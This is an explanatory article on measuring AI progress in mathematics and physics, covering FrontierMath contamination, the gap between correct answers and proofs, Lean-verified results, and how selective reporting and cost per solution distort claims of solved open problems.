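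OpenAI's access to the solutions was a good reason to distrust its score at the time, but later results suggest that such access doesn't explain the general rise in scores. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. The numbers are small, but the model did no better on the problems OpenAI had. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder.

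The rise was much faster than people had expected. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the feeling at the launch was that the benchmark would last for years and that no model would score above 5%. Epoch AI had described some Tier 4 problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades", a phrase quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), whose own system scored 48% on that tier in May 2026. (That was before the corrections, so the step from 48% to 88% is not an exact comparison.)

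Mathematicians gain nothing from the answers, because the problem writers already knew them. The 88% score matters only as evidence of what the system can do elsewhere, so it needs the same argument as a score on GSM8K.

### Right answers and sound proofs

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 12,345,678,901 odd numbers. The answer has 21 digits, so nobody could guess it directly. But a system can add up the first one, two, three and four odd numbers, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that each sum is the square of how many numbers were added, and square 12,345,678,901. Its answer will be right, even though it has not shown that the pattern continues.

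The same method fails on a similar problem. When straight lines join every pair of points marked on a circle, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31, not 32. Mathematicians want proofs because they need to know which of these two situations they are in.

FrontierMath's problems are far harder than these, but its scoring has the same gap because the program checks only the answer. For this reason, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) doubts that such datasets test mathematical reasoning. The reasoning behind a right answer may still be good. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, several mathematicians reviewed its solutions mostly favourably, though The Decoder reports that some criticised imprecise explanations.

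Judging written proofs takes a lot of expert time. The First Proof project gives AI systems problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that First Proof's second round needed thirty referees for 39 proofs of ten problems. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems.

Checking a proof takes people less work if the system writes it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. People then need to check only that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. But writing the proof this way can be an enormous job. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a question about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary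 mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI's second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids proofs by using problems whose answers are objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to search, but a program can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

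Epoch AI calls such a program a verifier and writes one for each problem. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians (Romik, Thomas Bloom and Daniel Litt) decides whether they are interesting enough. The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI retires each problem when somebody solves it and doesn't give models a percentage score.

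In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude. The day before, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although they had worked with AI. That problem asked for a polynomial whose roots have a particular symmetry, called M23. One of the solvers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was essential but people directed it.

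The first benchmark problem that AI solved, in March 2026, was a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) from a 2019 paper whose authors had tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI removed it from the benchmark in July because it judged the problem not notable enough. The removal has an innocent explanation, even though downgrading a problem after AI has solved it looks like moving the goalposts, and Epoch AI itself wrote that doing so would be disappointing. The benchmark's lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one was seven.

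Even a perfect system couldn't solve every problem in the benchmark. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

The format also leaves out most of mathematics. Romik points out that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, would fit the format, but a proof wouldn't. In mid-2026, he expected that AI's breakthroughs for at least a year would be fairly short proofs, mostly counterexamples and rare objects.

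That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers.

### What one solved problem establishes

The proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that Alpöge and Claude could prove it together, but not that Claude could have proved it alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

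A smaller result shows more clearly what a system can do without help. In 1931 Paul Erdős began to study sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, which are powers of two, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is.

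GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026. It proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model worked without human guidance, that Lean's checker accepted the proof, and that the attempt cost $405. They gave it three more attempts, and one succeeded with essentially the same argument, at a cost of $1,384.

A claim that a system solved an open problem also requires evidence that the problem was still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had found solutions that already existed. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician, but it is evidence of an ability to search the literature rather than to solve open problems.

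### Ten solved out of how many?

Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has solved ten open problems. The first company's AI attempted only those ten, while the second's attempted 10,000. If the problems are equally important, the benefit to mathematics is the same. But the first system solved 100% of the problems it attempted and the second solved 0.1%. At $300 per attempt, the first company paid $300 per solution and the second paid $300,000.

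A mathematician with a new problem should expect very different results from the two systems, at least if the problem resembles those the companies tried. If the first company chose ten easy problems that nobody had bothered with, its perfect record is little evidence that its system can solve hard ones. So a reader needs to know how many problems the company tried and how it chose them.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, including solutions to several famous problems. OpenAI described them as "a selection" and said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. That figure excludes anything it spent on problems the model failed to solve. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major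 problems without success, but he didn't say how many.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it published 372 groups of results and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. They also found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten results, so readers can't judge how much the wording of the other prompts helped. OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

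Adamczewski and Bloom introduced the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026, with the problems and the budget fixed in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, in one attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours.

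GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about sums doesn't count toward this score because the attempt went over budget. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. With the failures included, each solution cost roughly $10,000, which may still be cheap for an important theorem.

The model's chance of success varies widely between problems, so the 3% isn't its chance of solving any given one. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting the benchmark run, the model solved one of the two problems behind the 3% in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. After several failures on a problem of this kind, a mathematician will therefore usually gain little by asking the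 model again, though two of the three additional problems yielded one success in three attempts.

Another experiment shows why the choice of problems matters as much as the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a proof-searching system that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It settled nine, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's 3%, but other people had already written those statements in Lean for their own purposes, and nobody had selected them for interest or difficulty. Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some have easy solutions that nobody had looked for.

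According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. This is consistent with the 3% score, which describes what one model did with $300 per problem, because the 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts. The benchmark also requires proofs in Lean, which may keep scores below what the models can do in ordinary mathematical language.

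### Can a system choose worthwhile problems?

A system could solve every problem that people gave it and still be unable to do research alone. The best evidence of this gap comes from physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for research calculations with unpublished answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Many specialists changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that it needed a new answer. A typical problem among the 50 would take a world expert about a day or less.

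GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and the corrected answers matched the model's. So disagreement with the official answer had become poor evidence that the model was wrong. Without web access, it solved 46 and wrongly dismissed two of the others as impossible.

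Chandra and colleagues didn't exclude problems for being solvable by AI, so 98% is a fair estimate for calculations of this kind, though with only one run of 50 problems the true rate could be as low as about 89%. But they had advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. The remaining problems apply known techniques to a slightly different case. Solving them was new work but had little value of its own, so the score still matters mainly as evidence of ability.

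Despite such scores, Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Someone first has to build a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a more manageable question when the original proves too hard. They say they can't quantify these impressions, and other researchers may have had better luck.

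Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds much the same in mathematics. He writes that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A benchmark that supplies the statement can't measure the ability to discover it. In a fairer test, AI systems and mathematicians would each propose problems, and specialists who didn't know the source of each problem would choose the ones they would spend a year on.
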